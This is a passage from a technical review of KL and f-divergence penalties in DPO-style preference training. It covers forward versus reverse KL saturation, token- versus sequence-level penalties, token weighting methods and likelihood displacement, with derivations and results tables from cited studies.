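| Jensen–Shannon | u log u − (u+1) log((u+1)/2) | log( 2u/(1+u) ) | −∞ | Yes |
| Total variation | half the distance between u and 1 | −½ below 1, ½ above 1 | −½ | No |
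| Chi-squared | (u − 1)² | 2(u − 1) | −2 | No |

With chi-squared, the optimal policy gives zero probability to every response whose reward is more than 2β below λ. Two such responses can have quite different rewards, but we can't tell from the policy which is worse. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) avoids this by adding a KL term to chi-squared, which restores the infinite slope at zero. Total variation fails because its derivative takes only two values and so can't be inverted.

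The infinite slope has a drawback. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that any f-DPO loss, including ordinary DPO's, can reach its minimum on a recorded pair by driving the rejected response's probability to zero, whatever the reference model is. The divergences differ in how far that probability has to fall before the loss is close to its minimum.

### How the forward KL loss behaves

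Putting f′(u) = −1/u into the Bradley–Terry model gives the forward KL loss:

L = −E log σ( β π_ref(y_l | x) / π_θ(y_l | x) − β π_ref(y_w | x) / π_θ(y_w | x) )

This loss, like DPO's, uses only the two stored responses, so switching to forward KL changes only the function that converts a probability ratio into a reward. The loss doesn't directly measure whether the policy still covers the responses the reference would produce.

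Call the expression inside σ the margin, m, and write u_w and u_l for the ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. Each step of gradient descent moves the model in the direction

β σ(−m) [ (1/u_w) ∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) − (1/u_l) ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x) ]

DPO's update is the same except that it lacks the factors 1/u_w and 1/u_l. Both u_w and u_l equal 1 when training starts, so the two losses give identical updates at first and different ones only as the model changes.

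The table shows what happens at β = 0.1 if the chosen response keeps its original probability while the rejected one's falls. This is a reasonable first approximation because DPO typically works more by suppressing rejected responses than by raising chosen ones, according to the documentation for Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a widely used training tool. Falls are in nats, the units of natural logarithms, and the "push" is the number multiplying each response's gradient.

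| Fall in rejected response | Margin, reverse KL | Margin, forward KL | Push on each response, reverse KL | Push on chosen, forward KL | Push on rejected, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.048 | 0.046 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.043 | 0.013 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 5.4 | 0.040 | 0.0005 | 0.026 |
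| 5 | 0.5 | 14.7 | 0.038 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |

Under forward KL, the gradient on the rejected response first grows to about five times its starting size, then drops sharply. Once the response's log-probability has fallen by 5 nats, the margin is 14.7 and the pair has almost no further effect on training. After the same fall under reverse KL, the margin is 0.5 and the gradient is still three quarters of its starting size. Standard DPO, which uses reverse KL, would need a fall of 147 nats to reach a margin of 14.7.

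Five nats is very little for a whole response. Spread over 100 tokens, it means lowering each token's probability by about 5%.

A smaller β doesn't help much, because the forward KL margin grows exponentially with the fall in log-probability. Cutting β from 0.1 to 0.001 only increases the fall needed to reach a margin of 14.7 from 5 nats to 9.6. Under reverse KL, the same cut would increase it from 147 nats to 14,700.

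Raising the chosen response's probability doesn't help much either. Under forward KL, its implicit reward starts at −β and can't exceed zero, so at β = 0.1 the increase adds at most 0.1 to the margin. Jensen–Shannon has a similar ceiling of β log 2, or about 0.07, but its reward falls roughly in proportion to the drop in log-probability, as reverse KL's does. Its margin is 0.43 after the rejected response's log-probability falls by 5 nats. If the ceiling were the main problem, Jensen–Shannon should do badly too.

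The forward KL loss can also produce very large updates. If the log-probability of the chosen response falls by 5 nats and that of the rejected one by only 4, the gradient on the chosen response is about 300 times its initial size. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly can therefore dominate a batch, while correctly ranked pairs contribute almost nothing. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves a performance guarantee for forward KL DPO, but it assumes that the implicit reward stays within fixed limits, a strong assumption for a reward that changes this fast.

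Part of this early stopping follows from the objective itself. Suppose people prefer the chosen response 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. If β = 0.1 and the chosen response's probability stays the same, the rejected response's log-probability falls by only 2.4 nats at the forward KL optimum, compared with 10 for reverse KL. The same β therefore keeps the model much closer to the reference under forward KL.

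### What the experiments found

This calculation fits Wang and colleagues' results fairly well, though they don't make it themselves. Their main test used Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, and Anthropic HH, a dataset of human preferences between an AI assistant's responses. They took the training settings from Rafailov and colleagues, whose default is β = 0.1. They generated 25 responses to each test prompt to measure diversity. Self-BLEU measures how much the responses overlap, so lower is more varied, and distinct-2 is the share of two-word sequences that are different. The last column below is calculated from the formulas above, not taken from their experiment.

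| Penalty | Accuracy (%) | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 | Margin after a 5-nat fall, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.19 | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 | 0.50 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.80 | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 | 0.43 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.77 | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.199 | 1.2 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.72 | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 | 2.2 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.42 | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.202 | 4.6 |
| Forward KL | 54.30 | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 | 14.7 |

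Accuracy is presumably the usual DPO measure, the share of test pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. Guessing would score 50%. Since f′ increases with u, accuracy depends only on which response has the higher u, so accuracies are comparable across divergences.

All six accuracies are exact multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test set of 256 pairs and a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If so, reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon differ by a single pair. Accuracy does not vary smoothly across the α-divergences, but α = 0.5 beats α = 0.3 by only five pairs, which could easily be chance. Forward KL gets 33 fewer pairs right than reverse KL, too many to attribute to noise, and its accuracy is not clearly better than guessing.

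The accuracies fall roughly as the calculated margins rise, and the two penalties with small margins score almost the same. This supports the saturation explanation, though six numbers from one experiment can't establish it. One complication is that the standard DPO setup uses RMSprop, an optimiser that divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so gradients that shrank uniformly would lose little of their effect. But RMSprop can't restore the balance between pairs, which is where the forward KL loss differs most from DPO's.

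Switching to forward KL increased diversity less than raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose less likely words more often. At a temperature of 1.0, switching from reverse to forward KL lowered self-BLEU from 0.880 to 0.834. Keeping reverse KL and raising the temperature to 1.4 lowered it to 0.798. Forward KL still produced more diverse text at 1.4, with a self-BLEU of 0.757. Higher temperatures can make text worse, though, and Wang and colleagues didn't report quality at 1.4.

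Accuracy on stored pairs is also an imperfect predictor of the quality of a model's own responses. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions judged by GPT-4, Jensen–Shannon divergence beat reverse KL despite its slightly lower accuracy. It also beat the α-divergence, which did slightly better than forward KL.

Wang and colleagues also compared f-DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. They trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews in the style of IMDB, with a sentiment classifier supplying the reward. At the same divergence from the reference model, f-DPO achieved higher reward than PPO, even though PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores and they tried four penalty strengths for it. Reverse KL again gave the lowest entropy and forward KL the highest. This is good evidence for f-DPO as a training method, but it doesn't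 show that forward KL is a better penalty than reverse KL.

The study is from 2023, and its models were small even then. The HH comparison used one β, and only the calibration experiments used other, larger values. The HH results also leave out the original SFT model, so we can't tell whether the model trained with forward KL learned something useful while preserving diversity or barely changed.

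### A replication, and larger models

In *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison and included the SFT model. They again used Pythia 2.8B, Anthropic HH and β = 0.1. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with the dataset's preferred responses and with the SFT model's responses. Kim, Bae and colleagues' entropy and self-BLEU figures are on a different scale from those of Wang and colleagues.

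| Model | Win rate against preferred responses (%) | Win rate against SFT (%) | Entropy | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, before DPO | 33.5 | – | 3.508 | 0.096 |
| Reverse KL (DPO) | 48.5 | 71.5 | 2.801 | 0.145 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 52.0 | 70.0 | 2.723 | 0.139 |
| α = 0.1 | 47.5 | 64.0 | 3.125 | 0.123 |
| Forward KL | 34.5 | 55.5 | 3.354 | 0.088 |

The model trained with forward KL had a win rate one point above the SFT model's and similar diversity. Most of the diversity that forward KL seems to add in these experiments was probably already in the SFT model and kept during preference training.

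The evaluation used only 100 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little, and Jensen–Shannon's higher win rate than DPO's is weak evidence that it is better. Its entropy was slightly lower than DPO's, whereas Wang and colleagues found it slightly higher. The α = 0.1 result is more interesting, because entropy rose by 12% while the win rate against preferred responses barely changed. The win rate against SFT fell by 7.5 points, however, so the higher entropy may have come with some loss of quality. At α = 0.1, the margin reaches 14.7 after a fall of about 28 nats, compared with a fall of 5 for forward KL and 147 for reverse KL.

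Kim and colleagues also tried replacing the logistic loss with one that gives more weight to pairs whose margin is already large. With forward KL, this raised the win rate against preferred responses from 34.5% to 39.5% and lowered entropy from 3.354 to 3.237. Both changes are in the direction the saturation explanation predicts, but the change in win rate is within the noise.

They also ran a comparison with *f-PO* (2024), which, like Go and colleagues' method, changes the divergence to the target policy π⋆ rather than the penalty towards the reference. DPO in effect minimises the forward KL to π⋆, although *f-PO* labels this case "reverse KL". Switching to the true reverse KL to π⋆ cut entropy from 2.801 to 2.321 and left the win rate about the same, at 49.5%. Here the result matches the textbook labels, because the experiment changes how the policy fits its target.

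Neither study shows how forward KL DPO behaves on larger models. Kim and colleagues trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but not with f-DPO, and they tested f-DPO on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J only with chi-squared. Hugging Face's DPO trainer uses reverse KL by default and offers forward KL, Jensen–Shannon and α-divergences as alternatives. The default β is 0.1 for all of them, so anyone who changes only the divergence will repeat the comparison in which forward KL did badly.

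More recent comparisons come from reinforcement learning, and their results conflict. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), reverse KL worked better than forward KL on mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, probably because forward KL kept entropy higher than the task needed. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) favours forward KL and Jensen–Shannon for preserving a Llama model's ability to solve problems over repeated attempts. Neither method puts the forward KL term inside a logistic loss on stored pairs, so the saturation calculated above doesn't apply to them.

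## Does it matter whether the penalty is per token or per sequence?

Sequence-level reverse KL and the sum of the token-level reverse KLs have the same average value on the policy's own text, but they train the model differently. A sequence-level penalty discourages a token for all the divergence that tends to follow it, while a token-level penalty counts only the divergence at that position. Reinforcement learning experiments have produced conflicting results on which works better. A weakness of both penalties is that the total can be small even when a few important tokens change greatly.

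### The chain rule

Write h_t for the prompt plus the tokens before position t, and ρ_t for the log-ratio of the token at that position:

ρ_t = log( π_θ(y_t | h_t) / π_ref(y_t | h_t) )

The log-ratio of a whole response is the sum of its ρ_t, so reverse KL is the average of this sum over the policy's responses:

KL( π_θ(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) ) = E[ ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_L ], with y drawn from π_θ

Now take a single term and hold the prefix h_t fixed. The policy picks the next token, so the average of ρ_t over that choice is, by definition, the token-level KL at h_t. Replacing every ρ_t by this average gives the chain rule:

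KL( π_θ(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) ) = E[ Σ_t KL( π_θ(· | h_t) ‖ π_ref(· | h_t) ) ], with y drawn from π_θ

The sequence-level reverse KL equals the expected sum of the token-level reverse KLs only if the policy generates the prefixes. The same rule applies to forward KL, except that the reference model generates the responses and every token-level KL is also forward.

### Two different gradients

Changing the policy's weights affects the right-hand side in two ways. It changes the token-level KL at each prefix, and it changes how often each prefix occurs. A token-level penalty takes the sampled prefixes as given and differentiates only the KL at each one. Zhang and Ba write the two gradients in a form that makes the difference easy to see:

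sequence-level: E[ Σ_t ( ρ_t + ρ_{t+1} + … + ρ_L ) ∇ log π_θ(y_t | h_t) ]

token-level: E[ Σ_t ρ_t ∇ log π_θ(y_t | h_t) ]

The log-ratios before position t don't appear in either formula because their contribution averages to zero. They are constant for a fixed prefix, and the average of ∇ log π_θ over the next token is zero.

A sequence-level penalty can push the policy away from the reference at one token because of divergence at later tokens. For example, suppose the policy and the reference both begin a response with A or B, each with probability 0.5. After A they continue identically, but after B the reward has moved the policy 1 nat away from the reference. The sequence-level KL is 0.5 nats, all from the continuation after B. The token-level gradient on the first step is zero because the two models agree there, but the sequence-level gradient lowers the probability of B. If the continuations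 stay fixed, the sequence-level penalty is smallest when that probability is 0.27. The total KL is then 0.38 nats, including 0.11 from the first step.

A sequence-level KL penalty penalizes long responses more. If a policy diverges by 0.05 nats per token, another 200 tokens add 10 nats, which lowers the reward by one unit at β = 0.1. The sequence-level gradient includes this added penalty when it adjusts the probability of stopping, but the token-level gradient leaves it out.

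The RLHF objective contains the sequence-level penalty, so the token-level gradient is incomplete for that objective. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* proves this for a general class of per-token penalties. The optimal policies can differ too. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) compares the best policy for whole responses with the best policy for each next token when the penalty is towards the model that generated the training samples. Multiplying the next-token solutions together gives the whole-response solution only if their normalising constants add up to the same amount along every response, and in general they need not.

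### Which gradient works better?

Zhang and Ba nevertheless recommend the token-level penalty for reasoning models, whose responses are long and whose rewards are reliable. A plausible reason is that the sequence-level penalty is noisier. In a response of several thousand tokens, its weight on an early token is the sum of thousands of later log-ratios, most of which that token hardly affected.

The paper's experimental evidence comes from training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine. WARP, a method with a sequence-level penalty, averaged 10.6% over seven datasets, compared with 31.2% for GRPO. Both WARP and the paper's method use a reference model that slowly follows the policy. Adding such a reference model to GRPO, while keeping the token-level penalty, raised the average to 34.8%. But WARP and GRPO are different training methods, so the KL penalty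 may explain only part of the gap between them.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* argues for the opposite choice and tests a version of GRPO, called FRPO, that restores the missing terms. Ordinary GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, which is the response's reward minus the average for its group, divided by the group's standard deviation. FRPO then subtracts a different amount at each position:

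A_t = A_GRPO − β( ρ_t + ρ_{t+1} + … + ρ_L )

Subtracting the KL from the reward before normalising changes the group's average and standard deviation, and gives every token in the response the same penalty. Runs that did this collapsed at all three model sizes. FRPO needs only about ten extra lines of code, since training already computes the log-ratios.

The table gives pass@16 scores, in percent, on mathematics problems. AIME is a difficult school mathematics competition. The last column averages the scores on all six benchmarks.

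| Qwen3 base model | KL penalty | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | None | 25.8 | 16.8 | 49.5 |
| 1.7B | Token-level | 27.2 | 18.3 | 50.9 |
| 1.7B | FRPO | 27.0 | 20.3 | 52.2 |
| 4B | None | 29.4 | 34.2 | 59.1 |
| 4B | Token-level | 46.5 | 50.9 | 68.3 |
| 4B | FRPO | 41.1 | 42.2 | 66.6 |
| 30B | None | 53.1 | 27.5 | 64.6 |
| 30B | Token-level | 51.3 | 22.0 | 61.8 |
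| 30B | FRPO | 63.9 | 45.2 | 72.6 |

FRPO does far better than the token-level penalty with the 30B model, but worse on both AIME tests with the 4B model. The 30B result may partly reflect a poor baseline, because with the token-level penalty the 30B model solved 22% of the AIME 2025 problems, while the 4B model solved 51%. If the baseline used GRPO's usual estimator, the two methods also differ in the direction of the KL, because that estimator has the gradient of forward KL. These results and WARP's support opposite conclusions, and neither experiment changes only the gradient.

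### The same total from different changes

Suppose two policies each diverge from the reference by 5 nats over a 100-token response. The first diverges by 0.05 nats at every token, which is about what happens if the reference is evenly split between two words at each position and the policy chooses one of them 66% of the time. The wording shifts a little throughout, and the meaning may well stay the same.

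In the second case, 99 tokens don't diverge and one diverges by 5 nats. At that position, the policy almost always produces a token that the reference would choose about 0.7% of the time. If that token is "not" in an answer about whether two medicines are safe together, it reverses the advice.

Both penalties have the same value for both policies, because the token-level penalty is still a sum. Switching to it changes which tokens receive the gradient, but doesn't limit how far the policy can move at any one token. A limit at each position would do that, as would a penalty that grows faster than the KL. For example, summing the squared token-level KLs gives 0.25 for the first policy and 25 for the second.

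### KL along a stored response

DPO trains on stored responses, and the chain rule doesn't apply to them. One can still add up the token-level KLs along a stored response y:

SeqKL(y) = Σ_t KL( π_θ(· | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}) ‖ π_ref(· | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}) )

This is the sequential KL of the response y. Each term compares the two models' full next-token distributions after a prefix of y, even if the policy is unlikely to generate that prefix.

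Suppose the reference begins with A or B with equal probability, and the policy now begins with B 99% of the time. The KL at the first token is 0.64 nats. If the two models agree after A and diverge by 5 nats after B, a stored response that begins with A has a sequential KL of 0.64 nats. The sequence-level KL is 0.64 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.59 nats. Most of that comes from responses that begin with B, which the policy often generates and the dataset doesn't contain.

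The DPO loss sums ρ_t over the recorded tokens and doesn't use the rest of each next-token distribution. It therefore uses neither of these quantities, and the two gradients above don't apply to it. Every token in a stored response gets the same weight in the update.

### How far single tokens move in DPO

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how changing β affects individual tokens. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, based on Mistral and Llama 2, on about 64,000 preference pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset, with each starting model as the reference. They scored the results on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with its own and a statistical adjustment reduces the advantage of long answers. They also measured how often each model gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected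 one.

| β | Mistral score | Mistral: chosen more likely (%) | Tulu 2 score | Tulu 2: chosen more likely (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 43.5 | 8.50 | 43.9 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5 | 9.38 | 46.2 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3 | 9.96 | 48.3 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4 | 10.46 | 53.6 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5 | 7.86 | 60.5 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4 | Degenerate | 68.0 |

The best β was five to ten times smaller than the usual 0.1. With β below the best value, the models kept getting better at ranking the stored pairs, but their own answers got worse. Reducing β from 0.01 to 0.005 lowered the Mistral model's score by almost four points, and a β of 0.005 made the Tulu model's output degenerate.

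A possible reason is that a sequence-level constraint does not effectively prevent extreme changes to single tokens. Liu and colleagues drew this conclusion after averaging each vocabulary token's change in log-probability over the validation set. A small group of tokens changed far more than the rest, and this group grew as β fell. Among tokens that appeared at least 100 times, the end-of-sequence token lost the most probability.

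Outputs also became longer as β fell. At β = 0.01, the Mistral model's answers were 75% longer than before training. When the researchers removed the reference from the loss, even the best setting gave answers 3.6 times as long as the original model's.

A KL penalty does little to restrain length. If the reference ends its response after each sentence with probability 0.2, and the policy does so with probability 0.1, the average response doubles from five sentences to ten, but the sequence-level KL is only 0.37 nats. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.037 units of reward, so even a slight preference in the data for longer answers could outweigh it.

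Liu and colleagues tested neither a token-level penalty nor an explicit sequence-level KL penalty, so their study doesn't show that a token-level penalty would have done better. The preference data may also have rewarded some of the extra length.

Working with whole responses also allows the reference model to have a different tokenizer. In another of their experiments, they used Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the reference for the Tulu model, which divides text into tokens differently, and the best score rose from 10.46 to 11.17. Each model can still compute the probability of a complete response, but a token-level KL would require them to share a vocabulary.

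### Different weights at different positions

Since tokens matter unequally, several methods replace DPO's equal weighting with a weight c_t for each position:

margin = β Σ_t c_t ρ_t (chosen) − β Σ_t c_t ρ_t (rejected)

Ordinary DPO sets every token weight c_t to 1. If c_t is 2, that token's log-ratio counts twice in the margin, and the gradient on its log-probability roughly doubles.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, take the weights from an earlier DPO run. A token in a chosen response gets a weight above 1 if that run made it more likely, and below 1 if the run made it less likely. The rule is reversed for rejected responses. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, object that weights from a finished run don't fit the model at other stages of training. In their test, only about a third of the tokens with the highest weights early in training were still in the top fifth at the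 end. Se-DPO therefore recalculates the weights at every step with a small network. Its inputs are the size of the token's current implicit reward and the entropy of the reference model's next-token distribution, which is a rough measure of how noisy that reward is. The weights average 1 within each response.

Zhao and colleagues compared these methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using a reward model to choose the preferred responses. "Fixed weights" means Se-DPO with weights frozen early in training.

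| Method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) | Length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard win rate (%) | MT-Bench score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.8 | 38.2 | 36.2 | 8.2 | 1837 |
| Fixed weights | 41.2 | – | 38.3 | 8.1 | – |
| TGDPO | 42.5 | 40.1 | 40.5 | 7.9 | 1882 |
| Se-DPO | 50.6 | 47.4 | 43.3 | 6.9 | 2215 |

Se-DPO gained 9.8 points over DPO on AlpacaEval 2. Its largest gain on Arena-Hard, 12.2 points, came when a different model labelled the preferences. Its answers were 21% longer than DPO's, but most of the AlpacaEval gain remains after adjusting for length. The fall on MT-Bench, from 8.2 to 6.9 out of 10, is a more serious concern. In the run where the different model labelled the preferences, Se-DPO scored 7.4 overall on MT-Bench, with more than 9 on writing and role-play but only 3.9 on mathematics and 4.6 on coding. The method may make answers more appealing to a judge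 but less accurate.

Zhao and colleagues describe a high weight on a token as a weak KL penalty at that position. Their derivation implies the reverse, because it multiplies each log-ratio by that position's own β, so a high weight would mean a strong penalty. A higher weight does give the token a larger gradient, which is probably why the method can change the probabilities of important tokens more. The weights are easier to understand as how much each token counts in training than as a KL budget.

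Unequal weights also stop the normalising constants from cancelling, which DPO depends on. Each prefix now has its own constant, and the chosen and rejected responses pass through different prefixes. Zhao and colleagues therefore accept that their loss is an approximation. Zhu and colleagues drop the constants because they don't affect which of two policies does better on a given pair. However, the constants also affect how much each pair counts in the average, so dropping them can change the best policy overall.

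*SparsePO* (Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) also weights an explicit KL term. Its loss combines the weighted log-ratios with a weighted sequential KL for each stored response. A small network computes the weights, or "masks", from the reference model's internal activations, and many of them are exactly zero. If every mask is set to 1, the method reduces to token-level DPO (TDPO), which penalises the difference in sequential KL between the two responses.

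The reasoning behind SparsePO is nearly the opposite of Se-DPO's. Christopoulou and colleagues want the few tokens that determine a preference to stay close to the reference, so that the others are free to vary. Zhao and colleagues want the important tokens to move furthest. Both can't be right in general, and the results for SparsePO are too mixed to settle the matter:

- After training on conversations with Pythia 1.4B, SparsePO averaged 6.65 on a set of reasoning and instruction-following tests. DPO averaged 5.74 and TDPO at most 5.71, but the model before preference training averaged 7.22.
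- On MBPP, a set of programming problems, a 1-billion-parameter code model trained with SparsePO solved 64.8% at least once in 100 attempts, compared with 62.4% for DPO.
- On HumanEval, another programming test, the same SparsePO model solved 42.7% in 100 attempts, compared with 46.3% for DPO. Both models had trained on only 183 MBPP prompts.

The main objection to position-specific weights is that they add settings to tune and may emphasise noise. A token's implicit reward can be large because the token matters or because the reference model's prediction was uncertain there, and earlier work cited by Zhao and colleagues found large values on punctuation and line breaks. Se-DPO begins with a short period of ordinary DPO to let the rewards settle. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it scored 28.8% on Arena-Hard when this period was 4% of training, 22.8% when it was 20%, and 22.1% without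 it. Ordinary DPO scored 23.2%, so a poor choice of this setting removed the whole gain. Similarly, SparsePO's separate mask networks for chosen and rejected responses overfitted, so the researchers had to use a shared one.

TGDPO gives some contrary evidence. Zhu and colleagues took its weights from two earlier DPO runs, which scored 34.8% and 41.7% on AlpacaEval 2. The resulting models scored 42.8% and 43.9%, so the weights didn't need to come from a good model. However, TGDPO's gains are smaller than Se-DPO's, and it requires an extra training run.

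### What length normalisation does

A sum of token-level KLs grows with the length of the response, while an average does not. If every token diverges by 0.05 nats, the sum is 5 nats for 100 tokens and 50 for 1,000, but the average is 0.05 for both. Subtracting β times the average from the reward is the same as subtracting β/L times the sum, where L is the number of tokens. The penalty per nat is therefore ten times weaker in a response that is ten times longer, even for a single token that diverges by 5 nats.

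GRPO's original formula also divides the penalty by length, but it divides the reward term too, so the balance between reward and penalty at each token stays the same. The division does change the balance between responses, because a token in a 1,000-token response has a tenth of the influence of one in a 100-token response. Zhang and Ba average the KL in the same way as the reward term, at β = 0.001. Copying that β into a program that averages only the KL would make the penalty far weaker.

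In DPO, dividing each response's log-ratio by its length makes the effective β depend on length in the same way. With β = 10, a 100-token response is treated as it would be in ordinary DPO with β = 0.1, and a 1,000-token response as it would be with β = 0.01. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, that difference in β was enough to make the Tulu model worse than its starting point instead of better.

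## Should the penalty act on the chosen or the rejected answer?

A policy can lower its DPO loss while becoming less likely to produce the chosen response, as long as the probability of the rejected response falls by a larger factor. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on this effect, known as likelihood displacement. Some remedies act to keep the chosen response's probability up, and others reduce how strongly training lowers the rejected response's probability. Both can stop the chosen response from becoming less likely, but most of the gains in quality are small, and in one set of experiments the best model was the one whose chosen responses became less likely.

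### Why both responses can lose probability

Write Δ_w and Δ_l for the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. The DPO loss on one pair is then

L = log( 1 + exp( −β(Δ_w − Δ_l) ) )

Only the difference between the log-ratios matters, so both can fall by the same amount at no cost.

The table compares two policies at β = 0.1. It uses the reference probabilities from the loss plot in *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025).

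| | Chosen | Rejected | All other responses | Δ_w − Δ_l | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Policy 1 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 1.10 | 0.640 |
| Policy 2 | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.799 | 3.91 | 0.517 |

Policy 2 has the lower loss, although it produces the chosen response half as often as the reference does and puts 80% of its probability on responses that nobody compared.

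The loss permits this outcome, but something else has to bring it about. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the model's weights. A small DPO step moves the weights in the direction g_w − g_l, so the chosen response's log-probability changes in proportion to

‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l

If the two responses depended on unrelated weights, the second term would be zero and the chosen response would always gain probability. The chosen response loses probability only when the gradients overlap strongly and the rejected response's gradient is larger. Identical opening words don't matter, because their gradients cancel exactly. The overlap has to come from similar wording after the responses diverge, or from other pairs in the dataset.

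The rejected response's gradient also tends to grow during training. A model computes token probabilities from scores called logits, and the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This gradient is 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99 and almost 1 for a very unlikely token. So the chosen response's probability may rise at first, then fall once the rejected response has become unlikely.

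*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports this sequence in a toy network with four prompts and ten possible responses. The chosen responses gained probability early in training and then lost it, while the two responses missing from the preference data gained probability. The "3D" in the title stands for a drastic drop in the rejected response's probability, degradation into merely suppressing that response, and dispersion of probability to unseen responses.

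Their explanation instead comes from differentiating the loss with respect to the probabilities themselves, which makes the gradient on the rejected response larger than the gradient on the chosen one by a factor of π_θ(y_w)/π_θ(y_l). This factor has no upper limit. In an example from *AdaDPO* (2026), the chosen response has a probability of 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02, so the gradient on the rejected response is five times as large. This imbalance depends partly on the units. With respect to log-probability, DPO's gradients on the two responses are equal in size, and an appendix to *3D-Properties* shows that the token-level gradients are of similar size.

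Yan and colleagues also trained real models, Baichuan2-13B and Baichuan2-33B, on mathematics problems. They varied whether the responses came from the 33B model itself or from elsewhere. The table gives the 33B results, with log-probabilities averaged per token. The last column is the share of test answers that GPT-4 gave full marks. Before DPO, that share was 44.5%.

| Source of chosen response | Source of rejected response | Chosen, before → after | Rejected, before → after | Full marks (%) |
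|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | Same model | −0.360 → −0.363 | −0.363 → −0.367 | 47.5 |
| Dataset solution | Same model | −1.431 → −1.273 | −0.353 → −0.425 | 44.2 |
| Same model | Qwen | −0.346 → −0.344 | −1.120 → −1.433 | 44.5 |
| Dataset solution | Qwen | −1.284 → −1.227 | −1.145 → −1.223 | 46.6 |

The chosen responses lost probability only when both responses came from the same model and so were presumably most alike. This fits the overlap explanation. But this setting also gave the best test results, and both patterns held for the 13B model, so a slight fall in the chosen response's probability is not a reliable sign of bad training.

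There is a theoretical reason to expect some fall. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, point out that the average implicit reward of the reference model's own responses is

E[ β log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ] = −β KL( π_ref ‖ π_θ ), with y drawn from π_ref

Forward KL is the average fall in log-probability, from the reference to the policy, of responses sampled from the reference. This average is positive for any policy that differs from the reference. If supervised fine-tuning has trained the reference to imitate the chosen responses, they behave roughly like its samples, so their log-probability should fall too. In an experiment on summarising Reddit posts with Pythia 2.8B, the implicit rewards of both the chosen and rejected responses fell when the model was first fine-tuned on the chosen responses, but the chosen responses' rewards stayed above zero without that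 stage. The argument is exact only if the reference has learned the distribution of chosen responses perfectly, and it doesn't establish whether the probability moves to better or worse responses.

Accounts also differ on where the probability goes. Yan and colleagues describe it as scattering over unseen responses. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises work on a "squeezing effect", in which DPO takes probability from almost every response and concentrates it on the one that was already most likely. A model would become more erratic with scattering and more repetitive with squeezing. The toy network was a poor test of which occurs, because it had only two unseen responses.

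### How token-level DPO puts a KL on each response

Token-level DPO (TDPO) adds an explicit KL term for each of the two responses, with opposite signs. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that during ordinary DPO, the sequential KL (the sum of token-level KLs along a stored response) grew much faster on rejected responses than on chosen ones. TDPO is meant to control this imbalance.

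The derivation starts with an objective for a single next token z after a prefix h:

E[ A(h, z) ] − β KL( π_θ(· | h) ‖ π_ref(· | h) ), with z drawn from π_θ

This is a reverse KL penalty. A(h, z) is the advantage of z, meaning how much higher the final reward would be on average if z came next than if the reference chose the next token, with the reference writing the rest in both cases. The forward KL enters in four steps:

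1. Let Q(h, z) be the expected reward after choosing z. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy is π⋆(z | h) = π_ref(z | h) exp( Q(h, z)/β ) / Z(h).
2. Solving for Q gives Q(h, z) = β log( π⋆(z | h) / π_ref(z | h) ) + β log Z(h). The two responses pass through different prefixes, so their Z terms don't cancel as they do in DPO.
3. The reward of a complete response equals the expected reward at the prompt plus the sum of the advantages of its tokens. Both responses have the same prompt, so only the advantages affect which one people prefer.
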